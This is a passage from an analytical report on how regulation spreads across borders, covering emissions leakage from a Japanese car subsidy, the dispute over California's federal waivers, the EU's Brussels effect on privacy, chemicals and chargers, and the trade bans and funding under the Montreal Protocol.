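A simple calculation from the gains of 25.2% in Japan and 8.65% in the United States gives annual cuts of about 338,000 tons in Japan and 1.49 million tons in the United States, for a multiplier of 5.42. The American cut was larger, despite the smaller gain, because the United States had 5.4 million of the affected cars and Japan had 2.1 million, and because the average American vehicle covered 11,218 miles a year, compared with 3,206 in Japan. If Americans had driven only as far as the Japanese, the multiplier would have been about 2.3.

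The second figure, 4.04, comes from a simulation of both car markets with and without the subsidy. In the simulation, every carmaker can adjust its prices and fuel economy, including those whose cars the subsidy did not directly affect. The subsidy led these other cars to use about 2% less fuel in the United States but about 3% more in Japan. In total, emissions fell by 0.75 million tonnes a year in Japan and 2.27 million in the United States. A multiplier of 4.04 corresponds to a leakage rate of about −304%, which is negative because emissions abroad fell.

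Both multipliers are less precise than their two decimal places imply. Every car in Japan was potentially eligible for the subsidy, so Ito and colleagues had no natural comparison group there and compared the Japanese versions with models sold only in the United States. The resulting estimate of 25.2% has a margin of error running from about zero to 57%. A high multiplier also doesn't prove that a policy worked well at home. The Japanese cut is the denominator, so a subsidy that achieved less in Japan would have a higher multiplier for the same American gain.

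The policy was a subsidy, so carmakers could ignore it for any model that was too expensive to improve. A compulsory standard removes that choice, so firms might make a separate version for the strict market if compliance were expensive. Japan also accounted for about 15% to 20% of worldwide sales for most of the big Japanese carmakers. A country that buys 1% of a firm's cars would be unlikely to get the same response. A similar comparison using German data found a gain of about 8%, but the evidence comes from one policy in one industry.

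American fuel-economy rules also mattered because they limit the average across all the cars a firm sells. Japanese firms already met the limit comfortably in 2009. If they had only just been meeting it, better fuel economy in some models would have allowed them to sell more cars with poor fuel economy. In *Unintended Consequences from Nested State and Federal Regulations* (2012), Goulder, Jacobsen and van Benthem simulated this problem for greenhouse-gas limits that California and 13 other states planned to adopt. They found that higher emissions in the remaining states would offset most of the savings from new cars. A California standard can therefore cause leakage inside the United States if carmakers are only just meeting a national average.

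### Whether other governments followed

Perkins and Neumayer looked for Vogel's political mechanism in *Does the 'California Effect' Operate Across Borders?* (2012), using data on up to 147 developing countries. Countries that exported more cars and car parts to places with strict emission standards tended to have stricter standards themselves, as did countries with more foreign investment in their car industries. This fits Vogel's argument, but it is weaker evidence of cause than the Japanese study, which had a comparison group and a policy with a known date. A country with a successful car industry may have the engineers and regulators it needs for stricter standards whether or not its exporters ask for them. The strict markets also included Europe and Japan, so the result does not measure California's own influence.

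In *Is There a 'California Effect' in US Environmental Policymaking?* (2002), Fredriksson and Millimet asked whether stricter policy in California led other states to tighten theirs, measuring strictness by what industry in each state spent on reducing pollution. They found that California played at best a minor role.

These findings are compatible because the studies measured different things. Ito and colleagues measured the design of cars, which improved in the United States although no American government had copied the Japanese subsidy. Perkins and Neumayer measured the laws on cars. Fredriksson and Millimet's measure mostly reflects rules on how factories make their products. If New York adopts California's car standards, the cost falls on carmakers, who mostly build their cars elsewhere, and New York's factories need not change their spending on pollution control. Fredriksson and Millimet's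 measure could therefore miss even a strong California effect in cars.

Their result does count against the broader claim that a strict state leads other states to tighten environmental policy in general. Vogel's mechanism gives little reason to expect this effect for process rules. A chemical plant in Texas can sell its products in California without meeting California's limits on factory pollution, so its owner has made no investment that would lead it to want the same limits in Texas.

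### A power that Congress can withdraw

California can set its own car standards only while federal law allows it. In 2025 Congress cancelled three of the state's waivers under the Congressional Review Act, which lets a simple majority in both houses overturn a recent federal rule with the president's signature. One waiver covered a California rule that would have ended sales of new petrol-only cars by 2035, and the other two covered heavy trucks. President Trump signed the resolutions that June. The act also bars agencies from reissuing a cancelled rule in substantially the same form, which makes it hard for California to try again with a similar standard.

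The legal dispute is over whether a waiver is a rule. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, and the Senate's parliamentarian had both taken the view that a waiver is an order deciding a particular application, so the act does not cover it. Congress passed the resolutions anyway, and California challenged them in court. In June 2026 the state's air regulator was still arguing that the resolutions were unconstitutional and that its truck standards should take effect, as Setty (2026) reported in *Calif. Fights Federal Moves To Nix Its Truck Emissions Regs*.

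That same month the EPA reclassified four older waivers as rules, the earliest from 2009, and moved to submit them to Congress. The waivers cover cars and small off-road engines. California sued, and on 2 September Judge Beryl Howell ordered the agency to restore the waivers' status as orders. She wrote that the main problem for the EPA was that "the waivers themselves explicitly state that they are not rules". Her order is a preliminary injunction, which lasts only while the case continues, though she granted it partly because she thought California was likely to win.

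In October California asked for a ruling that would void the EPA's move altogether (Chiem, 2026, *Calif. Asks DC Judge To Void EPA's 'Unlawful' Waiver Moves*). The administration has appealed, arguing that Howell intruded on Congress's authority (Goldberg, 2026, *Courts Can't Nix Calif. Waiver Moves, EPA Tells DC Circ*). Oil and gas groups backed the appeal on 2 November, arguing that the Congressional Review Act bars courts from reviewing the matter (Setty, 2026, *Fuel Groups Say Courts Must Stay Out Of Calif. Waiver Fight*). The four older waivers therefore depend for now on a temporary order that a higher court could reverse.

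Unlike California, a national government such as Japan's needs no waiver to set car standards. Congress can also override a state's product rules, including California's AI laws. Even the threat that a standard will be overturned may weaken the California effect, because carmakers plan new models years ahead. A firm that expects a standard to disappear before its next model goes on sale has little reason to design that model around it, and even less reason to sell the cleaner version where no law requires it.

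## How European Union rules reach firms outside Europe

The European Union has about 450 million consumers, and no higher government can override the Union's rules as Congress can override California's. The legal scholar Anu Bradford argued in *The Brussels Effect* (2012) that the Union can therefore set standards for companies around the world just by regulating its own market. She expanded the argument into a book in 2020.

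The Brussels effect is de facto when firms apply a European rule to customers elsewhere even though no law there requires it, and de jure when another state writes the rule into its own law. A foreign firm that follows the rule only for its European sales is only complying with European law, and its customers elsewhere don't benefit.

Good evidence of a de facto effect would be a change in what a firm does outside Europe after the rule comes into force, compared with similar firms that do no business in Europe. The case for a de jure effect is stronger if exporters who already met the European rule lobbied for the foreign law, or if its drafters worked from the European text. Similar wording in the two laws is not enough, because both governments may have been responding to the same problem.

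### Market, regulators and political will

The first of the five conditions in Bradford's theory is a market too important for foreign firms to give up. Some firms depend on the European market more than others. Bradford (2014), in *Exporting Standards*, gives the example of a European directive on recyclable parts and toxic metals in cars. It had little effect on American carmakers, which sold almost no cars in the Union, but Japanese and Korean carmakers sold many there and adapted.

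The second condition is regulatory capacity, meaning expert officials with the power to punish firms or shut them out. Without it, even a large market gives a government little influence abroad. Privacy law shows the difference this makes. The Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, governs how organisations collect and use personal data. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (Yu, Yin and Zimmeck, 2026) reports that by March 2026 European regulators had issued 833 fines, worth about €3 billion, to companies for using personal data without a sufficient legal basis. Brazil modelled its own law closely on the GDPR, but its regulator has mostly punished data breaches and has done little about tracking on websites.

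The government must also want strict rules, because a firm that meets the strictest standard can usually sell everywhere. Until the 1980s, the United States more often had the strictest consumer and environmental rules, and European firms adapted to them. After that, the Union more often had the strictest rules, and American firms adapted. The Union has had no strict common standard on corporate tax to export, because its members disagree. When Bradford wrote, Ireland taxed company profits at 12.5% and France at 34%.

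### Why consumers matter for leakage

Bradford's fourth condition is that the rule applies to an "inelastic" target, one that cannot easily leave. Consumers are the main example. A toymaker that sells in Germany must meet European limits on chemicals in toys whether its factory is in Germany or Vietnam.

A product rule is the most direct answer to leakage. An owner has reason to move a plant when c > d + t + k, but a product rule removes the compliance cost c as a reason to leave, because the owner pays it on every European sale wherever the plant is. For those sales, moving is profitable only if it would have been profitable without the rule.

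Some leakage remains possible in other markets. Bradford notes that if the Union bans a product that people elsewhere still want, American producers may face less European competition in those markets. In that case the ban protects Europeans, but some of the remaining trade shifts to foreign firms.

Rules on production affect firms outside Europe much less than rules on products do. A company must follow European rules on working hours at its plants in Europe, but it can keep longer hours at its plants elsewhere and build its next plant outside Europe. Similarly, if the Union taxed financial transactions, traders could move their business to a financial centre outside it. To affect production abroad, the Union needs a trade measure such as its carbon border charge.

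### When a firm cannot separate its markets

Consumers who stay in Europe give a firm a reason to comply with European rules only there. The firm has a reason to comply elsewhere only if it finds treating its markets differently impractical or unprofitable, a condition Bradford calls non-divisibility. In *The European Union in a globalised world*, an interview about her book, Bradford (2021) said that this fifth condition explains the most in the theory.

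Firms that follow European Union rules in all their markets often do so because making one version of a product costs less than making two, as with cars. American farmers who grow genetically modified crops for buyers at home and other varieties for Europe have to keep pollen from drifting between fields and need separate equipment, storage and shipping containers. Some have decided to grow only varieties that the Union has approved.

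A European ruling can also take effect worldwide when a firm cannot comply with it in Europe alone. In 2001 the European Commission prohibited General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell, another American company. American authorities had already cleared the deal, but the two companies could not merge in America and stay separate in Europe, so the prohibition stopped the merger everywhere.

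Sometimes a company applies a single standard everywhere for technical reasons, for instance because it cannot separate its European customers' data from everyone else's. It may also do so to protect its reputation, since customers elsewhere may resent getting less protection than Europeans. Film distributors, which had none of these reasons to treat everyone alike, gave DVDs regional codes so that they could sell different versions at different prices.

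### Chemicals and chargers

REACH, the Union's main law on chemicals, dates from 2006 and applies to about 30,000 substances. The American government tried hard to block it. According to Bradford, Dow Chemical nevertheless announced that all its products would comply, wherever they were sold. Revlon, Unilever and L'Oréal reformulated all their products, and Estée Lauder used a single safety standard for 95% of its production.

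These examples suggest a de facto effect but do not measure its size. Bradford does not say how many companies kept separate formulas for other markets, and companies that did so had less reason to announce it. L'Oréal is French, and Unilever was British and Dutch, so their decisions show European firms applying the rule abroad. Dow, Revlon and Estée Lauder are better evidence that it reached foreign firms. There is also some evidence of a de jure effect. South Korea's chemicals law, in force since 2015, is similar enough to the EU's REACH that the industry calls it K-REACH.

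The common charger is a clearer case, because anyone can see which port a phone has. A 2022 law required new phones, tablets and cameras sold in the Union to charge through a USB-C port from 28 December 2024. Apple had used its own Lightning port on iPhones since 2012, but in September 2023 it put USB-C on every version of the iPhone 15, including those for countries with no such rule. Making a second version with a different port would have required extra engineering and another set of accessories, with little benefit to most buyers.

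The law was probably not the only reason Apple switched to USB-C. Apple had already put USB-C on some of its laptops and tablets, and most of its rivals were moving the same way. A study for the European Commission found that 29% of the chargers sold with phones in the Union in 2018 had a USB-C connector and 21% a Lightning one, while the rest used an older type. Apple might well have switched eventually without the law, in which case the law determined only the timing. Apple also kept selling its older iPhones in other countries after withdrawing them from the Union in December 2024, so even in this case the rule did not immediately spread to everything the company sold.

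### What websites did after the GDPR

To compare how websites handle personal data inside and outside Europe, Yu and colleagues visited the same popular sites from servers in ten countries. They counted connections to trackers, which record what visitors do online, often to target advertising. On the 420 sites they could compare across all ten countries, visits from Germany or Spain produced an average of 4.8 tracker connections, about half the average of 9.7 for the other eight countries. Visits from California produced 11.7. Many operators must have been checking where visitors were and tracking Europeans less.

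Of the 420 sites, 119 (28%) showed visitors in all ten countries a cookie banner, which tells them about tracking or asks for consent. Yu and colleagues see this as a moderate Brussels effect, but conclude that European law acts mainly as a "Brussels shield" for people in Europe. Even "moderate" may overstate the effect. The other countries generally require websites to notify visitors too, so some of these banners may not result from European law, and sites that show a banner do not necessarily track people less.

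The gap between countries cannot show whether people outside Europe also benefited from the GDPR, because they might have faced even more trackers without it. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking* (2024) addresses this by following publishers before and after the law took effect. In its main analysis, the GDPR reduced the number of trackers by about 3.9 per publisher. A stricter analysis compared European users of European sites with American users of sites outside the Union, who were the least likely to benefit from the law. If websites had extended the law's protection to people outside Europe, this second estimate should have been larger, but it was smaller, at 2.9. Any such spread was therefore probably limited.

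*The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024) offers weaker evidence for the same conclusion. After the law took effect, visits by people outside the Union fell by about 10% on European websites and rose by about 11% on others. If all the websites had applied the law to everyone, visits to both groups should have changed in much the same way. But the figures only compare totals before and after the law, and people's tastes in websites may have changed for other reasons.

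*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) concluded instead that the GDPR had a strong de facto effect. Both conclusions could be right about different kinds of conduct. A company may write one privacy policy for all its customers because two would be a nuisance, but run more trackers in countries that allow it because each tracker brings in money.

Similar laws do not guarantee similar protection. South Korea, like the Union, requires websites to obtain consent before they collect personal data for tracking. But Yu and colleagues found that 75.9% of popular South Korean websites connected to at least one tracker and only 1.8% displayed a cookie banner.

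### How firms keep a rule inside Europe

A firm's simplest response is to make a separate version for Europe, as the tracker counts show some websites did. The condition of non-divisibility was missing, because a website can identify a visitor's country automatically and keep two versions at little cost. Giving every visitor the European protections would mean losing advertising income from the rest of the world. Physical products are usually harder to separate by market.

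A firm can also delay its European release. Meta launched Threads, a social network for short posts, in about 100 countries in July 2023, but not in the Union until December. The head of the service attributed the delay to the difficulty of complying with new European laws. Non-divisibility was again missing, because Meta could run the service elsewhere while it worked on the European version. The Union's market was large enough to bring Meta in eventually, but the European version let people browse without a profile, so Threads still did not have a single worldwide design.

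The most drastic response is to withdraw from the European market. When the GDPR took effect, the *Los Angeles Times* and the *Chicago Tribune* blocked visitors from the Union. The condition of market size was not met, because a newspaper that depends on readers and advertisers in Chicago makes very little money in the Union, however large the Union's market is as a whole. Complying would have cost more than the European readers brought in. Google and Meta stayed because they had far more business to lose there.

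### Selected successes and other causes

Studying mainly the rules that spread can make the Brussels effect look stronger than it is. Bradford does discuss failures, including European rules on cars and labour, and she set out her conditions partly to get beyond individual anecdotes. But these conditions are hard to apply in advance, because outsiders often learn that a firm can separate its markets only when it does so. In 2014 Bradford described Google as forced to change its worldwide operations because it could not easily isolate its European data. The later tracker counts show that many websites can separate European visitors from others. Bradford had warned that technology might make products and services easier to divide, and that companies aware of the Brussels effect would have a reason to develop such technology. If she is right, the effect should weaken over time for software.

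Governments may also copy European rules for reasons unrelated to the market. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* attributes most of the copying of European data-protection law to the law's appeal as a blueprint. Bradford accepts that this happens. She said in 2021 that European rules are detailed and available in many languages, which helps countries with fewer experts to draft their own. She reasonably counts such copying as part of the de jure effect, but this means that a list of countries with GDPR-style laws is poor evidence that exporters or market pressure spread those laws.

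### American pressure on European digital rules

Bradford argued in 2014 that other governments could do little to stop the Union, because a trade war would hurt the country that started it and sanctions would often break World Trade Organization (WTO) rules. The Union had also shown that it could withstand retaliation when it kept its ban on hormone-treated beef after losing a WTO case and facing American sanctions.

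One of her own examples shows a limit to the Union's reach. The Union had required airlines to buy emission permits for entire flights to and from its airports, although only 9% of the emissions on a flight from San Francisco to London occurred in its airspace. The United States, China and other countries objected, and by 2013 the Union had suspended the requirement for flights between Europe and other continents.

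The present dispute is mainly about two European laws. The Digital Markets Act restricts how the largest technology companies treat competitors and customers, and the Digital Services Act governs how online platforms handle content and advertising. In February 2025 President Trump ordered his trade officials to scrutinise both, according to Mondaq's *The EU’s Upcoming Tech Sovereignty Regulations Could Further Disrupt US-EU Trade Negotiations*. That November his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked any cut in the 50% American tariffs on European steel and aluminium to weakening the two laws. A vice-president of the European Commission called this "blackmail", according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *Thrown under the omnibus*.

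The United States says the rules discriminate against its companies. Bradford answered a similar charge in 2021 by arguing that the winners in European competition cases are mostly other American companies, often the ones that complained. This is a fair point about competition cases, but it has not settled the dispute.

In July 2026 the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act. Trump responded that the United States would open an investigation under Section 301, an American law that allows tariffs against foreign trade practices the government considers unfair (Ingham, 2026, *Trump orders 301 investigation into EU over Google's €890m fine*). In late November the South Korean broadcaster SBS cited a Politico report that Trump administration officials were preparing investigations into digital rules in the EU, South Korea and Australia (*트럼프 행정부, 한국·EU·호주 디지털 규제 무역법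 301조 조사 검토*). The EU investigation had apparently still not begun on 28 November, when the Townhall opinion article *Despite Midterm Sweep, Trump Can Fulfill His Day One Promise to Americans* (2026) urged Trump to open it formally.

It is hard to say how much American pressure has achieved. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to soften several digital laws, including the GDPR and the AI Act. The European Council on Foreign Relations describes this as part of an attempt to appease Washington, but European businesses had also asked for simpler rules, and a 2024 report by Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, had blamed regulation for some of Europe's economic weakness. The fine on Google shows that American threats had not stopped the Commission from enforcing the Digital Markets Act. Burwell and Propp (2026), in *Digital sovereignty*, find that the main effect of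 the pressure so far has been to speed up the Union's efforts to depend less on American technology.

Bradford expected the main limits on the Union's power to come from divisions among its members, and tariffs could create them. When the United States links steel tariffs to the Union's digital rules, European steelmakers bear the cost of a law that does not regulate them. This gives them a reason to lobby against it, even if every technology company has found it worthwhile to comply.

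## The Montreal Protocol's ban on trade with countries outside the treaty

The European Union changes conduct abroad through the size of its own market. States can also act together, by agreeing in a treaty to refuse to trade with countries that stay out. The members of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, did this, and every member of the United Nations has since joined. The trade ban may not be the only reason, because the treaty also offered poorer countries extra time to comply and, from 1990, money. Many of them joined only after the money was offered.

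### What the treaty limits

CFCs were cheap, non-toxic and non-flammable, and manufacturers used them in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam, and to clean electronics. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift unchanged into the upper atmosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and the chlorine they release destroys ozone. Less ozone lets more ultraviolet light reach the ground, where it causes skin cancer and cataracts and harms crops.

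The treaty took effect on 1 January 1989. At first it required developed countries to halve their production and consumption of the five main CFCs by the late 1990s. Member countries later changed this to a complete phase-out, apart from a few essential uses, by the end of 1995. Developing countries that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year got ten years longer to meet each limit, and their phase-out date became 2010.

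### Bans on the chemicals themselves

Article 4 of the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* governs trade with non-parties, the states that have not joined. From 1 January 1990, members had to ban imports of the main CFCs and halons (gases used to fight fires) from non-parties. From 1 January 1993, they also had to ban exports of these substances to non-parties. The original export ban bound only developing countries (Gallagher, *The "New" Montreal Protocol and the Future of International Law*, 1992), but in 1990 the members extended it to all members.

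For rich exporters, the 1987 version had relied on an accounting rule. The treaty limits each member's consumption, which it defines as

consumption = production + imports − exports

From 1993, a member could no longer subtract exports to non-parties when calculating its consumption. Suppose a country is allowed to consume 80 units, makes 100 and exports 20 to a non-party. Its consumption is 80 under the old rule, which is within the limit, but 100 under the new one, so it has to cut production or persuade the importing country to join the treaty.

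As the members brought more chemicals under the treaty, they added matching trade bans. The treaty and OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) give these dates:

| Chemicals | Import and export bans | Ban on importing products that contain them |
|---|---|---|
| Main CFCs and halons | Imports January 1990, exports January 1993 | List in force May 1992, ban due within a year |
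| Other CFCs, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform | August 1993 | Members drew up no list |
| HBFCs, a group with few uses | June 1995 | Members drew up no list |
| HCFCs, a less damaging substitute for CFCs | January 2004 | No such clause |
| Methyl bromide, a pesticide | Within about a year of the 1997 amendment taking effect | No such clause |

A state can be a party to the Protocol for one chemical and a non-party for another, because each amendment needs its own ratification. Article 4 treats a state that has not accepted the limits on a chemical as a non-party for trade in that chemical. In 1997, 163 countries had ratified the original treaty, but only 116 had ratified the 1990 amendment and 72 the 1992 amendment.

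### Products, factories and the exemption

Article 4 also covers goods that contain the chemicals. In 1991 the members adopted a list of six kinds of product: vehicle air conditioners, refrigerators and other cooling equipment, non-medical aerosols, portable fire extinguishers, insulation boards and pipe covers, and pre-polymers, which are ingredients for plastics. Members had to stop importing these products from non-parties if the products contained the main CFCs or halons, but any member that objected to the list was exempt. Gallagher warned that weak control over products would seriously undermine the pressure on countries to join. Membership still rose from 71 states in June 1991 to 163 by 1997, so the weakness apparently did less damage than she feared.

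The ban on products applies only to imports, so Article 4 does not stop a member from shipping old CFC refrigerators to a non-party, much as Americans sent their old cars to Mexico. Gallagher urged the members to ban such exports. In 1997 African members asked for controls on exports of equipment that depends on CFCs, because used refrigerators were keeping their countries reliant on outdated technology. The members as a whole agreed only to recommend controls.

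The rules on technology are also fairly soft. Members promise to discourage, "to the fullest practicable extent", the export to non-parties of technology for making or using the chemicals. They also must not give new subsidies, aid, credits, guarantees or insurance for exports that would help a non-party produce the chemicals. So a private company that needs no government support could still sell a CFC plant to a non-party, unless its own government forbids the sale. Neither restriction covers equipment for recycling or destroying the chemicals, or for developing substitutes.

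Finally, members may trade with a non-party if a meeting of the members finds that the non-party fully complies with the treaty's limits and has submitted data to show it. The non-party must also comply with Article 4, so it has to apply the ban to other non-parties. With this exemption, the ban falls on states that do not limit the chemicals, whatever treaties they have signed. That could matter under trade law, which allows some environmental restrictions but not arbitrary discrimination between countries. As of 1997, the OECD knew of no trade dispute over the ban.

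### What the ban was for

The ban had two purposes: to stop production from moving to non-parties, and to make staying outside expensive.

Without the trade ban, a chemical company might have closed its plant in a member country, opened one in a non-member country and shipped the CFCs back. The condition for moving a plant is c > d + t + k, and an import ban in effect makes the transport cost t infinite for every sale to a member. The plant could still sell to non-members, but that market shrinks with each country that joins.

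The cost of staying outside depended on the country. One that made no CFCs would lose its main suppliers. A producer would lose its export markets for the chemicals, and a country that exported refrigerators would lose customers for those. A developing country that joined could go on using CFCs for years under the ten-year delay. If it stayed out, it faced being cut off at once. (Why threats of this kind can make countries join is a question for the theory of treaties.)

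Very few companies are known to have moved plants to escape the treaty. The OECD counts this as a success for efforts to widen membership, including the trade ban, but a new CFC plant was also a poor investment once the countries with the largest markets had set a date to stop buying. The ban could not stop CFC production from growing in developing countries that had joined and were using the ten extra years they had to comply.

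Consumption of CFCs and halons grew in some Asian and Latin American countries, but this growth was small next to the cuts elsewhere. The OECD published figures for the main CFCs and halons in 20 countries and regions, weighted by the damage each chemical does. Between 1986 and 1994, consumption fell by about 880,000 tons in the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia together (the Russian figure is for 1993). It rose by about 59,000 tons in eight Asian and Latin American countries, and China accounted for three-quarters of that rise. If the treaty had caused all of the growth, the leakage rate would have been about 7%. The true rate was probably lower, because rising incomes were allowing many more people to buy refrigerators and air conditioners.

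### Why the ban on goods made with CFCs failed

The most ambitious part of Article 4 concerned goods made with CFCs but not containing them. Manufacturers used CFCs to make many products, from electronics to flash-frozen food. A ban on such goods from non-parties would have been a process rule, extending the treaty's limits to how foreign factories made their goods. In 1987 the negotiators could not settle whether this would work, so they gave the parties five years from the treaty's entry into force to decide.

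In 1992 the members asked their panel of technical and economic experts to study the question, according to the meeting report by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP). The experts reported the following year. A laboratory could have found traces of the chemicals in some goods, but only at great expense. No traces remained in others, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent that then evaporated. The experts concluded that the cost of detecting the very small amounts used to make each product greatly outweighed the benefit to the ozone layer.

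The members accepted this advice at their 1993 meeting in Bangkok. According to UNEP's *Decision V/17*, they decided that a ban or restriction on goods made with the main CFCs and halons was "not feasible" under the treaty "at this stage", and asked the experts to review the matter regularly. Members had added similar clauses for some other chemicals in 1990 and 1992, but by 1997 they had restricted no goods on this basis, and the OECD thought it unlikely that they ever would. They wrote no such clause for methyl bromide, because it is practically impossible to verify whether a grower or shipper has used it.

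"Not feasible" covered two problems. Some goods carried no evidence of whether they were made with CFCs, and for others the evidence was too expensive to collect. Members could have enforced a ban on goods made with CFCs without testing, by presuming that electronics from a non-party were made with them unless the manufacturer proved otherwise, much as the European Union's carbon border charge applies high default values to importers without data. But they would have needed trustworthy inspections in countries that had refused to join, for products with parts from many suppliers. By late 1993 this would hardly have been worth the trouble, because most of the important exporters had joined and electronics companies were finding other ways to clean their circuit boards, many of them cheaper.

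The clause may still have had an effect before the members gave it up. From 1987 to 1993, a government that stayed outside the treaty could not be sure that its electronics exports would escape a ban. Thailand, South Korea, India and China all joined in that period.

### When and why countries joined

Twenty-three states and the European Economic Community signed the treaty in September 1987. Apart from Mexico, very few developing countries joined before the members' London meeting of June 1990, after which membership grew quickly. The import ban on CFCs had started in January 1990, and the London meeting agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, which helps developing countries pay for compliance. These events were only six months apart, so the timing of the growth in membership doesn't show how much each contributed to it.

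Evidence from individual countries is more informative. Jha and Hoffmann's *Achieving Objectives of Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, a collection of case studies for the United Nations' trade and development body, looks at why Thailand, South Korea and India joined the protocol.

Thailand is the best evidence that the ban worked. It joined in 1989, before the Fund existed. It made no CFCs and would have lost its main suppliers by staying out, and its exports increasingly depended on industries that used CFCs, especially electronics. The case study finds that the threats to its CFC supply and its exports played a key role in its decision. The ten-year delay also made joining cheaper, but many other developing countries had been offered the same delay and still had not joined.

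South Korea, which joined in 1992, had little to fear from the ban on the chemicals themselves. Its factories made 36% of the CFCs and similar chemicals it used in 1989 and 52% in 1990, and it could probably have become self-sufficient. But it exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, and the possible ban on goods made with CFCs put those sales in the United States and Europe at risk. The ban on products containing CFCs also threatened its exports of refrigerators and air conditioners.

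Jha and Hoffmann accept that the trade rules influenced Korea, but they take its late accession as a sign that the rules mattered less than some people claim. However, Korea may have joined late because it was worried about the rules on products, not about supplies of CFCs. It would then have had no urgent reason to join in 1990. The list of products took effect in May 1992, which fits a decision to join that year.

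Financial help is a poor explanation for Korea's decision to join. In 1992 Korea consumed 0.62 kilograms per person, twice the limit for the developing-country terms, so it had no right to the ten-year delay and had to pay into the Fund. It cut consumption to 0.29 kilograms in 1993 and regained developing-country status the next year, but accepted a resolution asking countries in its position not to draw on the Fund. According to the OECD, Korea was instead classed as a developing country when it joined and reclassified afterwards. Korea may therefore have hoped for some help, but in both accounts the money on offer was far less than it expected the change to cost.

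India also joined in 1992, but mainly because it expected money and technology on favourable terms, according to the case study. Its aerosol and foam industries sold mostly at home and needed no imported CFCs, so a trade ban could not hurt them much. Trade may have played a small part, because Indian companies were building more CFC capacity than the country needed and could not have exported to members if India had stayed outside the treaty.

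China joined on 14 June 1991, according to LegaCarta's *Protocol to the 1985 Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer*, a year after the agreement on the Fund. Like India, it had made clear that it would join only if there was enough money. Its refrigerator exports fell by 58% between 1988 and 1991, while Chinese firms that switched to CFC-free technology exported more. The trade ban did not yet cover products, so the fall probably came from foreign buyers already turning away from CFCs. That pressure would have continued whether or not China joined.

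The OECD reported in 1997 that many commentators thought the trade rules had clearly affected membership of the treaty, and it referred readers to Duncan Brack's 1996 book *International Trade and the Montreal Protocol* for further examples. It also cites Brack for its own leading example, Korea, so the OECD and Brack are not fully independent sources for this effect.

*Trade, Emissions, and Environmental Spillover* (Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman, 2023) is a more systematic study of later decisions, namely how quickly countries ratified amendments to the treaty. Countries that had signed regional trade agreements ratified sooner, especially if the agreements contained clauses on ozone-depleting chemicals. Lundberg and colleagues suggest that governments did not want to risk their gains from trade. This fits the claim that trade encourages membership, but the first agreements with ozone clauses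 took effect only in 1994, after the accessions in dispute. The clauses could also have worked through the trade agreements themselves, some of which require compliance with the Montreal Protocol.

### The Multilateral Fund

The Fund pays the "agreed incremental costs", meaning the extra expense of complying with the treaty. For example, if a factory has to replace its equipment to make refrigerators without CFCs, the Fund can pay the extra cost. Developed countries contribute in proportion to their United Nations dues, and may provide up to 20% of their share as direct aid. A committee with seven members from developed countries and seven from developing ones approves the projects, which the World Bank and three United Nations agencies help carry out.

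The members set aside $160 million for 1991 to 1993 and added $80 million to cover India and China. They then agreed on $510 million for the next three years and $540 million for the three after that. By 1997 the World Bank's share of the projects was worth $250 million and was due to eliminate more than 50,000 tonnes of consumption, at roughly $5,000 a tonne.

The treaty also protects developing members if funding or technology falls short. A country can notify the other members that it cannot meet its limits for this reason. They must then consider the matter at their next meeting, and cannot start non-compliance proceedings against it in the meantime. India and China could therefore join without having to bear the whole cost if richer countries failed to pay.

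Paying for compliance had drawbacks. The Fund was slow to pay out in its first years, and each tightening of the limits became a negotiation over payment. The OECD also reports that the prospect of compensation led to a rapid build-up of capacity to make the chemicals, since a country with more factories to convert could claim more.

### Substitutes and the producers' own interests

Companies found replacements for CFCs faster and more cheaply than almost anyone had expected. Texas Instruments saved over $300,000 a year by redesigning its electronics production so that circuit boards needed less cleaning. In Thailand, imports of CFCs for use as cleaning solvents fell by almost 95% after 1993, largely because other methods cost little more and most of the goods were exported to environmentally conscious markets.

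Cheap substitutes help explain why countries met their limits, often ahead of schedule, but they explain the early accessions less well, because governments didn't yet know about the savings. When Korea was deciding whether to join, it expected the change to be very expensive, and American industries had argued in the 1980s that there were no affordable alternatives. Later joiners could see that costs were falling.

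Some CFC producers had their own reasons to want a treaty. In October 1986 DuPont, the major American producer, announced that substitutes could be on sale in volume within five years if companies had the right incentives. Limits on CFCs would provide those incentives. As Gallagher notes, firms in countries with strict national rules were also at a disadvantage as long as their foreign competitors had none. They stood to gain if their rivals had to follow the same rules, like the German carmakers who already fitted catalytic converters for America.

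Producers' interests help explain why the United States and other producing countries accepted the treaty, but not why Thailand did, since it had no CFC producers. In India, these interests may have made compliance harder, because foreign companies owned the technology for an important substitute and there were few other suppliers.

### What the evidence can and cannot separate

The case studies show that the trade ban could matter without the Fund, as in Thailand, and that the Fund could matter with little help from the ban, as in India. They don't show how much each policy contributed in the many countries that joined later, most of which imported their CFCs and were also eligible for the money. Even a perfect record of each government's motives would not fully separate the two contributions, because each policy's effect depended on the other. For example, the Fund brought in India and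 China, which had nearly 40% of the world's people. That left few countries outside the treaty for a non-party to trade with, which helped make the ban a stronger threat.

Nor did the ban ever face a determined holdout with a large economy. India and China were the obvious candidates, since both could have supplied their own markets. The other members paid them to join and never found out whether a long trade ban would have changed their minds. By 1997 only 24 countries remained outside, with about 120 million people between them. Most were newly formed or at war, and none was a significant producer or consumer. The record is good evidence that a trade ban can influence countries that depend on imports of the chemicals or on exports of the products. It tells us very little about countries that depend on neither. (The ban was also no protection against smuggling, or against hidden production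 inside member states such as the CFC-11 later traced to China.)

### The Kigali Amendment and HFCs

At a meeting in Kigali in 2016, the members extended the treaty to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which companies had adopted as substitutes for the earlier chemicals. HFCs do not damage the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. Over a century, the most common one warms the climate about 1,300 times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. Developed countries must cut their production and consumption of HFCs in stages, to 15% of an agreed baseline by 2036.

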